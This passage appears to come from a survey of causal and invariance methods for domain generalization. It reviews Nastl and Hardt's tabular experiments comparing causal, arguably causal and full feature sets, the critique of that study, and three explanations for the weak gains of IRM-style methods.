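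It is hard to say which features of an image are causal, so tables with named columns allow a more direct test. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into environments.

For each task, they used published research and expert advice to choose two sets of columns. The "causal" set contained only columns that almost certainly influence the target and that the target is unlikely to influence. The larger "arguably causal" set added columns with a plausible but less certain influence. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 columns were in the causal set: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was one of six columns that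 diabetes probably affects.

They then trained many standard models on each set and on all the columns, about 42,000 models in total. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every column had the best accuracy in both the training and new environments, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set came second. The drop in accuracy between environments was no smaller for the causal set, except for hospital mortality, where the causal models avoided a drop by predicting the more common outcome for nearly everyone. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the more common outcome.

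Adding columns that the target probably influences to the causal columns also improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such columns. On the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them, IRM and four related methods never outperformed a standard model that used the arguably causal columns. ICP returned causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the chosen causal columns were not stable. They re-examined three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models. In the income task, place of birth and race were on the causal list, but their relation to income changed considerably between environments. Many columns off the list had a stable relation to the target. Some columns may have been on the wrong list, or unmeasured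 variables may have affected both the columns and the target. In either case, the earlier study did not compare stable features with unstable ones.

A simulation illustrates the point. In it, Y depends on one column, x, and on several others, r, whose combined contribution changes sign between training and testing. A model that uses x alone does better than the full model after this change, but worse if nothing changes. The example is slightly awkward because r appears in the equation for Y, which in a structural equation model makes r a cause of Y and the change of sign an intervention on Y itself. The simulation still shows that the benefit of removing a column depends on how its relation to the target changes, whatever its causal role.

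Nastl and Hardt anticipated part of the objection. They acknowledge that their lists are approximations and that hidden variables may affect the relationships. They also tested 500 random sets of columns for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. This result is reassuring for tasks with few columns, such as childhood lead exposure with seven, but it is weaker evidence for hospital mortality, which has 7,491.

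The only exceptions came from a task that involved predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Every random set that beat the full one left out the column for the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the result. A cause can therefore harm prediction if its effect differs between environments. Nastl and Hardt give a similar example from education research, where smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. The invariance of causal mechanisms is an assumption that social data may often violate.

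They say their results do not contradict the theory, whose guarantee concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Probably either the shifts in these tasks were too mild for that guarantee to matter, or the lists of causes were too incomplete for it to apply.

### Three explanations for the weak gains

Invariance methods could fail to beat ordinary training because the environments do not identify the right features, because training does not find the right predictor, or because the wrong predictor scores just as well on the test. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) argue that overall accuracy cannot distinguish the causes of failure, and they propose splitting the error into components.

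An analyst who knows the right predictor can use two comparisons to tell the three explanations apart. If the right predictor does no better than ordinary training in the test environment, the problem is the test. If it does better there and scores better on the training objective than the model that training found, optimization failed. If it does better in the test but not on the training objective, that objective and the training environments are not enough to identify it. The exact IRM constraint might still identify it, since IRMv1 can have false solutions that the exact constraint excludes.

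On Colored MNIST, the grayscale model stands in for the right predictor. It is far more accurate in the reversed environment than an ordinarily trained model, so the test does penalize reliance on colour. Exact IRM also has the right solution on this dataset. The remaining problem is in training and the choice of settings, which is consistent with the rise in IRM's DomainBed score from 51.8% to 70.2% when the experimenter used the test environment to choose settings. There is further evidence that the penalties are part of the problem, since training with several of them moved a network away from the right answer even when it started there, as reported earlier.

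No one knows the right predictor for natural photographs, so the evidence is less direct. Most datasets have too few environments for the general guarantees to apply, but the causal features may still be identifiable, since two well-chosen environments can be enough in special cases. The best evidence that a lack of environments explains poor results comes from experiments that change the variety of the training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, training on more kinds of misleading correlation improved results on new kinds, although the models could have improved in an easier way than by identifying causes.

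*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that networks which rely on backgrounds often learn the relevant features of the object as well. Retraining only the last layer, on data in which the background no longer predicts the label, matched or beat more complex methods. In these cases, ordinary training had learned the useful features but given them the wrong weights. However, retraining needs data that break the misleading correlation, so it adds the missing variety as well as changing the training. Its success therefore does not show that a better optimizer could have done as well with the original environments.

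The third explanation has the most direct support on standard benchmarks, because Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they audited. On such datasets, even an invariance method with enough environments and perfect optimization could be less accurate than ordinary training. This explanation cannot account for the results on Colored MNIST, where relying on colour sharply lowers test accuracy. It also leaves open how invariance methods would perform under a stronger test shift, because a dataset can have both too few environments and too mild a test shift. To separate those two problems, an experimenter could keep a test environment that reverses a known correlation and vary only the training environments, first adding ones that repeat the correlation and then ones that weaken or reverse it.
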